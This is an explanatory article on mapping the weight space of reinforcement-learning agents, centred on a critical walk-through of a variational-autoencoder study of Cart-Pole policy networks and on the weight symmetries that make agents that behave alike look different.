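# Mapping the Weight Space of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

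## What is the weight space of a population of agents?

The weight space of a neural network is the set of all values that its adjustable numbers, called weights, can take. Each trained network is one point in that space, so a population of a thousand networks of the same design is a thousand points. To map the weight space of reinforcement-learning agents, researchers train a population of them and look for patterns in where the points lie, such as whether good agents are close together, whether agents with the same strategy are, and whether an agent with a hidden flaw lies far from the others. This method is part of weight space learning, a young branch of machine learning that uses trained networks as its data. Most work in that branch studies networks that classify or store images. Agents are harder to study this way because what matters is how they behave over a long run of decisions,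 which their weights encode only indirectly.

### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game or a simulated machine. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, together with the next observation. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide gives moving a robot, pressing a button on a game controller and making a trading decision as examples of actions. These steps repeat until the episode ends, for example when a game is over. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Chance usually affects the return, so researchers average it over many episodes before they compare agents. Training changes the policy to raise this average. Nobody tells the agent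 which action was right, so two agents can reach the same return with quite different policies.

Cart-Pole is about the smallest task that shows all of this. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, to keep the pole upright. In the standard implementation, documented on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches the step limit (200 steps in the older version, 500 in the newer). The return is therefore the number of steps the pole stayed up, and a perfect agent in the older version scores 200.

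### From a network to a point

The four observations vary continuously, so no table could list an action for every situation. A policy network, a neural network that implements the policy, computes the action instead. One hidden layer of 30 units is enough for Cart-Pole; Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Embeddings*, trained 74,000 networks of that design for an early map of agents. The computation takes two lines:

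h = σ(W₁s + b₁)

q = W₂h + b₂

Here s holds the four observations, h the 30 hidden values, and q one score for each action. The function σ bends each hidden value so that the network can represent more than a straight-line rule. In the simplest scheme the agent takes whichever action has the higher score. W₁ connects 4 inputs to 30 hidden units and so contains 4 × 30 = 120 numbers. Each hidden unit also has an offset of its own, its bias, which adds 30. W₂ connects 30 hidden units to 2 outputs, another 60, and the outputs have 2 biases:

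4×30 + 30 + 30×2 + 2 = 212

Those 212 numbers determine the network's scores for every possible observation, regardless of how they were produced. They usually come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, instead had two large language models write all the weights of small policy networks directly from a description of the task. In each of 18 runs across three environments, the first policy they wrote reached the best achievable probability of meeting the stated requirement. This is possible because weights can encode rules. For example, let relu be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole-number input f and threshold c, relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) equals 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise,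 so two hidden units can act as a switch. Nothing in gradient descent favors such a tidy arrangement, and someone who reads a trained network's weights one at a time will usually learn very little.

The network can be treated as a point by writing its weights as a single list, called the weight vector. The usual method, described in *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020), is to go through the layers in order, listing each layer's connection weights and then its biases. Any order works if it is the same for every network. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, 212 numbers locate a point in a space of 212 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the ordinary formula for distance still applies. A population is a set of networks with the same architecture, used as a dataset in this way.

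Ordinary distance is a poor guide, though. Eilertsen and colleagues warn that two networks from the same training recipe may lie further apart than two from different recipes, partly because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its behavior. This is why researchers are interested in maps that an algorithm learns from the population, instead of raw distances.

### Three uses of a map

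A map replaces each agent's weight vector with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that represents the agent. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation z = φ(θ), where the function φ takes the weight vector θ and returns the embedding z. If each embedding has two numbers, every agent can be plotted as a point on a page.

The simplest use of the map φ is to find which agents are near each other. If φ is good, neighbours resemble each other in some way that matters, and a researcher with an unfamiliar agent can look up the known agents closest to it. The closest is the θᵢ in the collection that minimizes ‖φ(θᵢ) − z_q‖, where z_q is the unfamiliar agent's embedding. But a map can sort agents by the random numbers their training started from just as well as by skill or strategy.

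Another function, ψ, maps the embedding to a prediction about the agent, ŷ = ψ(φ(θ)). The prediction might be the agent's return, or whether it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Predicting the return is unnecessary for Cart-Pole, since running the agent for 200 steps takes only a moment. Prediction from the weights is more useful when episodes take a lot of time or resources, or when the behaviour rarely appears in an ordinary run.

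The most demanding use goes in the opposite direction, from a point on the map to a working agent. This requires a generator G with θ = G(z), which lets a researcher choose a point where no trained agent lies, build the corresponding agent and watch it play. Some maps don't support this. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes several ways to embed policies, one of which uses trajectories, the records of what a policy saw and did, instead of weights. That method covers any policy, even one that is not a neural network, but it gives no direct way to turn an embedding back into a policy.

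### Autoencoders and latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that supplies both φ and G. For Cart-Pole, the encoder φ compresses an agent's 212 weights into k numbers, perhaps two or ten, and the decoder G turns those k numbers back into 212 weights. Training runs one agent after another through the pair and adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, the gap between θ and G(φ(θ)). The k-number codes lie in a low-dimensional space called the latent space, and a map of agents is usually a picture of this space.

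Compression can reveal structure because it reduces each agent to only two numbers. If agents were scattered evenly through all 212 dimensions, two numbers would not be enough to reconstruct them. Reconstruction can be good only to the extent that the population lies near a lower-dimensional shape, such as a curved sheet. *Weight Space Learning*, a 2026 invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents as the field's central hypothesis that trained networks occupy lower-dimensional structures in weight space. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) propose the related hypothesis that a very large set of policy weight settings yields a much smaller set of distinct behaviours. They argue that the complexity of the environment, rather than the size of the network, should determine how many dimensions those behaviours need.

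A latent space may need more dimensions than the shape it represents. A circle is one-dimensional, since a single angle locates any point on it, but it can't be laid on a line without cutting it or making different points coincide. Tenedini and colleagues cite a theorem that 2d + 1 latent dimensions are always enough for a shape of dimension d, though fewer may be enough in some cases. A flat picture of a population can therefore have tears and overlaps that come from the flattening rather than from the agents.

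The axes of a latent space have no predefined meanings, so the researcher colours the points afterwards, by return or by training setting, and looks for a pattern. A decoder that gets each of the 212 weights nearly right may still produce an agent that drops the pole, because small errors in the weights can add up to a different action. Tenedini and colleagues therefore train their autoencoder with a behavioural loss, which compares the actions of the original and rebuilt policies and allows the decoder to output different weights from the originals.

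### Correlation

Claims about a map often come down to a correlation, for instance between the return that a model predicts from the weights and the return the agent really gets. Pearson's correlation between two quantities X and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

E is the average over the population, μ is a mean, and σ here is a standard deviation. The result is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising line, −1 when they fall exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend.

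The division removes the scale of both quantities, which is convenient but can mislead. A predictor that gives every Cart-Pole agent exactly half its true return has a correlation of 1, yet it underestimates the best agents by 100 steps. Correlation can also miss a strong relationship. If agents in the middle of a map do well and agents at both edges do badly, position is a good predictor of return, but the correlation between them may be close to zero.

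### One network or many

Most interpretability research examines the inner workings of a single neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides this work into three steps: decomposing the network into components, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. The components may be features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, or circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out one computation.

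In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. They trained linear probes, which are very small classifiers, to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would step and which way it would push boxes later in the episode. These probes did far better than probes that had only the board to go on. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. So the agent forms a plan and uses it to choose its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports something similar for a Sokoban network on a larger, 40-by-40 level. The plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed, but after the researchers adjusted the weights, the plan spread further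 and the network solved the level.

A map of weight vectors treats each network as a single point, so it cannot show which units hold a plan or how the plan grows.

But the finding of Bush and colleagues concerns one agent. It doesn't show whether a second training run, from different random starting weights, would also produce a planner, how many distinct solutions the task allows, or whether this one is typical. These are questions about a population of agents, so dissecting a single network can't answer them, however well it is done. Dissection also has trouble with broad phenomena. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence in relatively well-scoped phenomena, such as the circuits language models use to continue a repeated pattern.

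Training a population of agents takes a lot of computation. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million steps of play, and a thousand such agents would need 250 billion, which partly explains why people who map agents favour simple tasks like Cart-Pole. A map also holds only for the population used to make it, and an agent from a different training recipe may land anywhere on it. A pattern on a map is a correlation until someone tests it. With a decoder, one can move a point, rebuild the agent and run it to see what changed, though this is a coarse experiment because it alters all the weights at once.

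### Where the idea came from

Researchers first compared separately trained networks by their activity rather than their weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. To test whether the networks had learned the same things, Li and colleagues paired the units of one network with those of another by correlating their activations over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst around 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some that the other lacked. Chang and colleagues began their work on agents with the same question of whether separately trained networks learn the same things.

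Researchers then began building datasets of networks. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights during training, and labelled each with the settings that produced it. They then trained other networks to predict the labels from the weights. These networks could predict five of the six settings tested with fairly high accuracy, including which images a classifier had trained on and which optimiser had trained it. The exception was batch size, the number of examples per training step. Much of this information could be recovered from just 5,000 consecutive weights. The method used to set the starting values left the most distinctive local mark on the weights, which should worry anybody who hopes to infer behaviour from them.

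*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) held the architecture fixed and varied what the networks had to imitate. When the networks imitated five simple machines, the best classifiers identified the right machine from the weights alone in 99 or 100 per cent of cases. With 100 randomly generated machines and much larger networks, the best classifier managed 46 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. *MLDS* links a network's weights to what it learned to do, which is closer to what a map of agents needs.

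By the time of the thesis *Hyper-Representations* (2024), researchers had built an explicit research programme on the claim that trained networks populate a structure in weight space. Han and colleagues divide the field into three branches: understanding, which covers the geometry and symmetries of weight space; representation, which covers embeddings and predictions made from them; and generation, which covers producing new weights. They note that researchers have tested most methods on small or medium-sized networks. Their catalogue of ready-made populations ranges from more than 1.4 million tiny networks that each store one picture to ten vision transformers and 240 models fine-tuned from them. It includes no populations of reinforcement-learning agents.

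## How was the first map of agents made, and what did it show?

Chang and colleagues at Columbia University made the first map of agents built from their weights. They proposed that a trained agent could have an embedding, as words and faces already did. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and simple arithmetic on such lists can be meaningful. For instance, the difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Chang and colleagues spent much of their study looking for directions along which agents get better at balancing the pole in Cart-Pole.

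Earlier maps of agents showed behaviour. *Agent-Case Embeddings for the Analysis of Evolved Systems* (Ashlock and Lee, 2013) mapped agents produced by an evolutionary algorithm, including simple virtual robots and players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Ashlock and Lee compared agents by what they did on many instances of a problem, so agents with different internal designs could share a map. Chang and colleagues, who started from weights instead, call that work very similar to their own.

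### From 74,000 networks to 32 coordinates

Chang and colleagues spent over a week training their 74,000 networks on a cloud computing service, varying the training time, the settings and the random seed. They chose Cart-Pole because it is easy, by one measure about 200 times easier than recognising handwritten digits.

They call these policy-gradient networks, but the training they describe is Q-learning. In Q-learning, each output of the network estimates the total future reward if the agent takes one possible action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent learns from stored past steps and acts at random less often as training goes on.

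Chang and colleagues scored each network by its survival time, measured as its average return over 100 test episodes, with a maximum of 200 steps. Randomness in the simulator changed a score by at most 5 steps. For comparison, an agent that picks its actions at random lasts 22 steps on average, and one that always pushes the same way lasts 9.

The network that learned from these agents' weights, CartPoleGen, is a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder gives each agent a single point in latent space, and the decoder may produce anything from the empty space between the points. A variational autoencoder gives each agent a small cloud instead. For each of 32 latent coordinates the encoder outputs a centre μₖ and a spread σₖ, and the coordinate is a random draw from that cloud:

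zₖ = μₖ + σₖεₖ

Here εₖ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder has to rebuild the agent's weights from a slightly different point each time, so it learns to turn nearby points into similar weights. Because all the randomness is in ε, gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ.

For each weight vector θ, training maximises

L = E[log p(θ | z)] − D_KL(q(z | θ) ‖ p(z))

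The first term measures reconstruction. The decoder's output θ̂ is the centre of a bell curve over possible weight vectors, and log p(θ | z) is the log of the curve's probability density at the agent's real weights. If the curve's width is fixed, this equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, Σ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)². Maximising the term therefore brings the rebuilt weights close to the originals, on average over the agent's cloud.

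The second term keeps the clouds together. The cloud of one agent is q(z | θ), while p(z) is a standard bell curve in every coordinate, the same for all agents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the cloud departs from that common curve. For bell curves it is the sum, over the 32 coordinates, of

½(μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − log σₖ²)

The penalty is zero for a coordinate with centre 0 and spread 1. Moving the centre to 2 adds 2, and shrinking the spread to 0.1 adds about 1.8. Without this penalty, training could shrink every cloud to a point and push the points far apart, which would help reconstruction but leave empty space between them again. If the penalty were too heavy, all the clouds would coincide and the embedding would contain no information about the agent.

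Neither term measures how well an agent balances the pole. An error of 0.1 in a weight is penalized equally whether that weight decides most of the agent's moves or hardly matters. If skill shows up on the map at all, it is because agents of similar skill happen to have similar weights.

Other designs did no better. Chang and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a second network that separates real examples from generated ones. The second network improved too quickly for the generator to learn from it. CartPoleGen also produced a similar distribution of agents when its encoder and decoder had only linear layers. A linear decoder can only add up fixed directions in weight space, so the structure CartPoleGen captured may have been close to flat.

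### How well the generated agents played

Chang and colleagues split the population into four groups by survival time. They trained a separate version of CartPoleGen on each group and another on all 74,000 networks, then tested 200 networks generated by each version. The table gives mean survival times in steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Group | Networks in training set | Trained networks | Generated networks |
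|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 steps | 25,608 | 21.8 (11.5) | 11.0 (9.7) |
| 51–100 steps | 9,400 | 69.7 (14.2) | 77.3 (46.5) |
| 101–150 steps | 10,103 | 132.6 (13.1) | 127.0 (55.3) |
| 151–200 steps | 28,889 | 184.9 (16.3) | 116.4 (58.6) |
| Combined | 74,000 | 106.7 (73.3) | 136.7 (42.8) |

Although the combined version learned only from weights, its networks kept the pole up for 136.7 steps on average, six times as long as random play. Random weights would not do this, so the generator must have captured something that working agents share.

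The generated networks also lasted longer on average than the trained ones, which had a mean of 106.7 steps, but this doesn't mean that the generator improves agents. About 74 per cent of the trained networks are in either the worst group or the best, so few are near the average. The standard deviation was 73.3 for the trained networks and 42.8 for the generated ones, which suggests that the generator produced more middling networks and many fewer at either extreme.

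The method did worst on the best group, whose trained networks averaged 184.9 steps while its generated networks averaged only 116.4. The generator that learned only from the best agents produced agents that averaged 20.3 fewer steps than those from a generator that learned from the whole population, including more than 25,000 very bad agents. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 networks in each sample, it is about four times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

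Chang and colleagues suspect that the model's single bell curve is a problem. If good agents form several separate clusters in weight space, one broad curve will also cover the gaps between them, and a network drawn from a gap may not work. Separate clusters are likely, because reordering the hidden units of one good agent gives many equally good weight vectors elsewhere in the space.

The other groups show how loosely weights and behaviour are connected. Survival times for networks generated from the 51–100 group had a standard deviation of 46.5, against 14.2 for the networks they came from. Some lasted far longer than any agent in that group, and others dropped the pole much sooner. The generated networks stayed close to the training data in weight space, as the generator's objective required, but not in survival time.

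It is also unclear how new the generated networks were. Chang and colleagues say they sampled from the autoencoder's posterior, which in their notation is the distribution for one trained agent. If they meant this literally, the samples were noisy copies of trained agents. Sampling from the shared distribution p(z) would have been a harder test.

### Do good agents learn the same things?

Once they had a generator, Chang and colleagues asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features, a question Li and colleagues had asked about image classifiers. They concluded that there are many ways to succeed at Cart-Pole and only a few ways to fail, the opposite of what they had expected.

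Like Li and colleagues, they paired the units of two networks by correlation, with 10,000 varied states from the simulator in place of images. Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the absolute activations of unit i in the first network and unit j in the second. They made the pairs in two ways. In a matching, every unit has exactly one partner. In a semi-matching, each unit of the first network gets the unit it correlates with most, even if another unit already has that partner. The convergence distance is the difference between the two totals:

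CD = Σᵢ ρ(i, semi(i)) − Σᵢ ρ(i, match(i))

Chang and colleagues print the subtraction in the opposite order. Li and colleagues point out that the semi-matching total is never the smaller of the two, so the printed formula could not have produced the positive distances in the study.

Suppose unit A of the first network has a correlation of 0.9 with unit X of the second and 0.3 with unit Y, while unit B has 0.8 with X and 0.4 with Y. The semi-matching pairs both A and B with X, for a total of 1.7. The matching can use X only once, so the highest total is 1.3, from pairing A with X and B with Y. The distance is the difference between the two totals, 0.4. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units have a distance of zero, and Chang and colleagues interpret a low distance as a sign that networks have converged on the same features.

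They took ten good networks, which survived about 191 steps, and ten bad ones, which survived about 29, and averaged the distances between all pairs in each group. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming 45 independent pairs per group.

| Layer | Good networks, mean ± SD | Bad networks, mean ± SD | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 2.75 ± 1.96 | 3.13 ± 1.7 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
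| Output | 0.32 ± 0.49 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 0.23 | 3.1 |

Good networks were closer to each other in the hidden layer than bad ones were, and further apart in the output layer. Chang and colleagues conclude that good agents learn similar representations but make different decisions, whereas bad agents learn different representations but make the same bad decisions. They suggest that the balance between left and right pushes matters more than their order. For example, two agents that alternate between left and right both keep the pole up, even if they start with opposite pushes and so disagree at every step, whereas two that always push left make identical decisions and drop it.

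This is an attractive story, but the numbers are too weak to carry it. Ten networks make 45 pairs, so the standard error of the hidden-layer gap is

√((1.96² + 1.7²) / 45) ≈ 0.39

and the gap itself is 0.38. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size, so there is almost no evidence here that good agents share more of their representations than bad ones do.

The output gap looks better, at about three standard errors, but the 45 pairs are not independent. Each network is in nine of them, so one odd network can affect a fifth of the distances being averaged. If each group counted as only ten independent measurements, the output gap would be about one and a half standard errors. The distances among good networks have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Since a distance can't be negative, a few very distant pairs probably make up much of that mean.

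Even with more networks, the convergence distance would be hard to interpret. It is low whenever each unit correlates best with a different unit of the other network, even if those correlations are weak. If each unit correlates at 0.2 with a different unit of the other network and at 0.1 with all the rest, the matching and the semi-matching coincide. The distance is then zero, even though the two networks have very little in common.

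The problem is worse for the output layer, because the agent's decision depends on which of its two outputs is higher, and the distance never compares them. Swapping the two outputs in a copy of a good agent makes the copy push left whenever the original pushes right. The two agents disagree in every state, but the distance between them is zero because each output still has an exact match in the other network. Reordering makes sense for hidden units, which have no fixed meaning, but not for outputs, where one means left and the other means right.

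It would be more direct to compare the actions themselves. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the disagreement between two policies πᵢ and πⱼ as

E_{s∼μ}[D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s))]

where s is a state drawn from some reference distribution μ, π(· | s) is the set of probabilities that a policy gives to the possible actions, and D is a measure of how much two such sets differ. For Cart-Pole agents that always take the higher-scoring action, D could be 1 when the two choices differ and 0 when they agree. The result would simply be the share of states in which the agents disagree. It would still depend on which states go into the test. Good agents rarely let the pole tilt far, so two of them might act quite differently in states where it is about to fall without this ever affecting their play.

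All twenty networks that Chang and colleagues compared came from CartPoleGen. The good ones came from the version for the best group and the bad ones from the version for the worst, so a difference between good and bad networks may be a difference between the two generators. The bad ones were also unusual for their generator. Its networks lasted 11.0 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7, so one that lasts 29 steps is nearly two standard deviations above the average. This comparison doesn't show whether trained agents would follow the same pattern.

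Later evidence makes it less likely that representations and decisions are cleanly separate. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses experiments on agents with a very narrow internal layer. Agents whose starting weights favoured different actions also developed different patterns of interference between their internal features. How closely two agents' representations agree can therefore depend on the policies they end up with.

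### Between and beyond two agents

If skill varies smoothly across a map, the agents on a line between a bad agent and a good one should get steadily better. Chang and colleagues tested this by taking two embeddings, z₁ and z₂, and following the line

z(α) = (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂

This gives the first agent at α = 0 and the second at α = 1. Values in between interpolate between the two agents, and values above 1 extrapolate past the second in the same direction. For each pair, they decoded 20 points from α = 0 to α = 1.5 and measured how long the resulting agents survived. Mixing the weights of the two networks directly in the same proportions gave different results, which they attribute to the nonlinear generator.

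In a blog post about the study, Chang and colleagues name three patterns. In the one they call a slope, survival time rises from the weaker agent to the stronger one and keeps rising for a while beyond it. The agents in their example all lean to the right, including the interpolated and extrapolated ones. Extrapolating as far as α = 1.5 brought large gains for that pair, but they warn that the gains may be small and level off sooner for other pairs.

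In a valley, the agents in the middle are much worse than those at either end. In the example, two agents lean the same way, but the agent interpolated between them swerves the other way, accelerates harder and soon drops the pole. The extrapolated agent leans the same way as the original two and lasts longer.

A hill is the opposite of a valley. One agent leans left and the other right, and an agent between them avoids leaning either way and stays up for a long time. An agent extrapolated beyond the second leans in a similar direction to it, and performance often falls.

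Chang and colleagues present α as a way to tune an agent's performance, but it works that way only for slopes. They acknowledge many cases in which the agents in between did far better or far worse than both original agents, but don't say how common each pattern was. They did find that when the agents in between did far better, the original agents' networks were often far apart in convergence distance. One such pair had a hidden-layer distance of 12.5, while two pairs that gave slopes had distances of 1.82 and 2.77.

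Hills are probably the most informative of the three. If moving along the line gradually changes how far the agent leans, there should be a balanced agent between a left-leaning one and a right-leaning one, and survival should be highest there. But this doesn't explain valleys, where the agent in the middle leans away from both of its neighbours. Moving along a straight line through the latent space evidently changes several things at once, and in at least some places the line passes through regions where the decoder produces poor agents.

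### Repairing damaged networks

The generator's last test was to repair networks with missing weights, which Chang and colleagues suggest could help to protect the integrity of AI systems. They took a network, set a random fraction of its weights to zero, and sampled 200 candidates from CartPoleGen. One criterion picked the candidates closest to the damaged network on the surviving weights:

Σ (Wᵢ − Cᵢ)², summed over the surviving weights

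Here W is the damaged network and C is a candidate. The other criterion took the same sum over all the weights, including the zeros, so it favoured candidates with small weights where the damage was. The algorithm then ran the ten closest candidates in the simulator and returned the first whose survival time was within 5 steps of the original network's.

The repair succeeded at some of the ten levels of damage. At the others it was partial, with the survival time off by at most 15 steps. The two criteria performed about equally well, though the one that counted the zeros did slightly better. This is odd if the surviving weights were guiding the search, because the zeros contain no information about what was lost.

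The repair sometimes worked even when every weight was gone. With no surviving weights, the first criterion can't separate the candidates, and the second picks those with the smallest weights. The only remaining information about the original is its survival time, and the algorithm accepts any network that lasts about as long. This is a simpler explanation than the one Chang and colleagues suggest, which is that CartPoleGen may have memorised the network.

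A rough calculation shows how easy that can be. If the generated networks' survival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 42.8, as in the combined set, and the lost network's time is near the middle, about one candidate in eleven would fall within 5 steps of the lost network's time. Ten random candidates would include at least one success about 60 per cent of the time. So a successful repair shows that CartPoleGen can produce an agent of similar skill, but not that the repaired agent has the old weights or plays in the same way.

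Testing for memorisation requires comparing the generated weights with the training set. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, did this for four later generators, three of image classifiers and one of networks that store 3D shapes. For three of the four, the generated networks were much closer to some training network than the training networks were to each other. Adding random noise to trained weights was about as effective as these three generators at producing networks that were both different and accurate. The fourth generator had learned from successive snapshots of a single training run, and its output resembled simple averages of those snapshots. Chang and colleagues made no such comparison, so CartPoleGen may have been doing something similar.

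### What the method needed

Chang and colleagues reported that CartPoleGen did not reproduce the distribution of its training data well, and that changing its architecture brought no significant improvement. It also needed many training networks. When they repeatedly cut the number in the 51–100 group tenfold, the fit got worse each time. They suggested that a generator that learned while the agents were still training might need fewer networks, but did not test this.

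The most serious limit was the size of the networks. Chang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 21,840 weights and an accuracy above 95 per cent. None of the networks it generated reached 30 per cent accuracy, while guessing would give about 10 per cent. They note that agents which see images would probably need at least this many weights. They contrast weights with recorded sound, which also has many dimensions but is fairly smooth and far less sensitive to errors.

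The two experiments also differed in how many example networks they had per weight. Chang and colleagues had about 350 networks for every weight in the Cart-Pole architecture, but fewer than one for every two weights in the digit classifiers. The failure could therefore be due to the size of the networks, the shortage of examples, or both. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues later generated working digit classifiers in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022). They used a similar number of training runs, about 10,700, but kept 200 snapshots from each and trained a generator with 378 million parameters. Their classifiers were smaller, with 7,960 weights, and the generated ones reached 94 per cent accuracy when Zeng and colleagues tested them.

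## Why can agents that behave alike have very different weights?

A policy network's weights determine its behaviour, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. Some changes to the weights leave every output unchanged, and others alter the outputs only in states that the agent never encounters. A map based on raw weights can therefore place two agents far apart even though they behave identically. Researchers have several remedies for this, but each has a drawback.

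### Reordering the hidden units

Take a network with one input s, two hidden units that apply relu, and one output. Its input weights are (1, −1), its output weights are (1, −1), and it has no biases. It computes

f(s) = relu(s) − relu(−s) = s

An agent could steer with this network by pushing right when the output is positive and left when it is negative. Now swap the two hidden units, so that the input weights are (−1, 1) and the output weights are (−1, 1):

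f(s) = −relu(−s) + relu(s) = s

The two networks compute the same function, but their weight vectors, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), differ in every entry and are a distance of 4 apart. The average of the two vectors is (0, 0, 0, 0), a network that always outputs 0 and so can't steer, even though it is only a distance of 2 from each steering network.

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 30 units has 30! orderings, about 2.65 × 10³², and random starting weights make each equally likely. Even if all 74,000 Cart-Pole networks in *Agent Embeddings* had learned the same function, the chance that at least two had the same ordering would be about 1 in 10²³. A network with D hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴰ orderings. For two layers of 256 units, a common size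 for policies, that number has more than 1,000 digits.

Researchers who evolve networks met this problem early. Their genetic algorithms cross two good parent networks by mixing their weights, and the offspring are often useless, like the average above. This is usually called the competing conventions problem (Uriot and Izzo, 2020, *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*).

The ordering of units may also help to explain why raw weights did so badly in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*. One test was to predict a policy's payoff in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. A linear predictor given the policy's full table of action probabilities had 72 per cent less error than a guess of the average payoff. With the raw weights instead, it had 17 per cent more error than the guess, and the codes from a plain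 weight autoencoder did no better than the guess. The number of weights, more than 130,000 in each network, may also have contributed.

### Rescaling and sign flips

For any positive number c, relu(cx) = c · relu(x). Multiplying a relu unit's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c therefore doesn't change the network's output. If c is 100 for the first unit of the steering network, the weight vector moves a distance of about 99, to (100, −1, 0.01, −1), but the network still computes f(s) = s. While reordering gives a huge but finite number of equivalent networks, rescaling gives a continuous curve of them for every unit, with no limit on how far apart they can be.

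Units that apply tanh, another common function, have a different symmetry. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 30 such units has 2³⁰ (about a billion) equivalent sign patterns for each ordering of its units.

If an agent always takes the higher-scoring action, even more sets of weights produce the same behavior. Doubling all the output weights and biases, or adding 5 to both output biases, changes the scores but not the agent's choice.

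### States that the agent never visits

The equivalent networks described so far would make the same choice in every possible state, but agents can also play identically if their networks differ only in states where they never have to act. Suppose that one hidden unit of a Cart-Pole network computes relu(θ − 0.21), where θ is the pole's angle in radians. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, about 0.209 radians, so this unit outputs 0 whenever the agent has to act. Changing its output weights from 0 to 1,000 would therefore not affect any episode. This equivalence depends on the rules of the environment, so it can't be found from the architecture alone.

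A policy's occupancy measures how often it visits each state. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, define it as an average over the steps t = 0 to T of an episode:

d_π(s) = (1/(T + 1)) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s | π)

If two policies choose actions in the same way in every state that the first one visits, their occupancies are equal, even if they would act differently in other states. Both start in the same states and take the same actions, so at every step they reach the same next states with the same probabilities. Tenedini and colleagues add that even policies with different action probabilities can produce nearly the same record of states and actions, because of how the environment works.

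Fraschini and colleagues warn that two policies with nearly identical action probabilities can visit very different states, because small differences compound from one decision to the next. They cite a bound on how far apart two policies' occupancies can be, which for an episode of H steps is H times the largest divergence between their action probabilities in any state. Over 200 steps, the bound allows the occupancies to differ by up to 200 times that divergence.

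In an extreme case that Gross found, a language model wrote a policy that took an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states in a dataset but met a safety requirement about fuel with probability 1. After the language model edited the weights, the policy took an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of those states but met the requirement with probability 0. Gross computed both probabilities with a model checker, a program that follows the policy through every state it can reach. The results don't depend on the order or scale of the hidden units, or on what the policy would do in states it can't reach.

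### Summary statistics and sorting

The simplest remedy is to describe each layer by numbers that don't depend on the order of its units. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) did this for policies trained on a maze game and a platform game, starting from the mean, variance and five percentiles of each layer's weights. They also tried a convolutional network, which treats the weights as a picture and detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. Those patterns depend on the order of the hidden units, which is a matter of chance.

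Statistics of each layer's weights don't record which weights are connected across layers. If the steering network keeps its input weights at (1, −1) but its output weights change to (−1, 1), it computes −s and always pushes the wrong way. Each layer still contains one 1 and one −1, so its statistics are unchanged. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) gives evidence that this missing information matters in practice. For recurrent networks trained to do arithmetic, a predictor that respected permutation symmetry but kept the connections estimated their success rates significantly better than one based on statistics.

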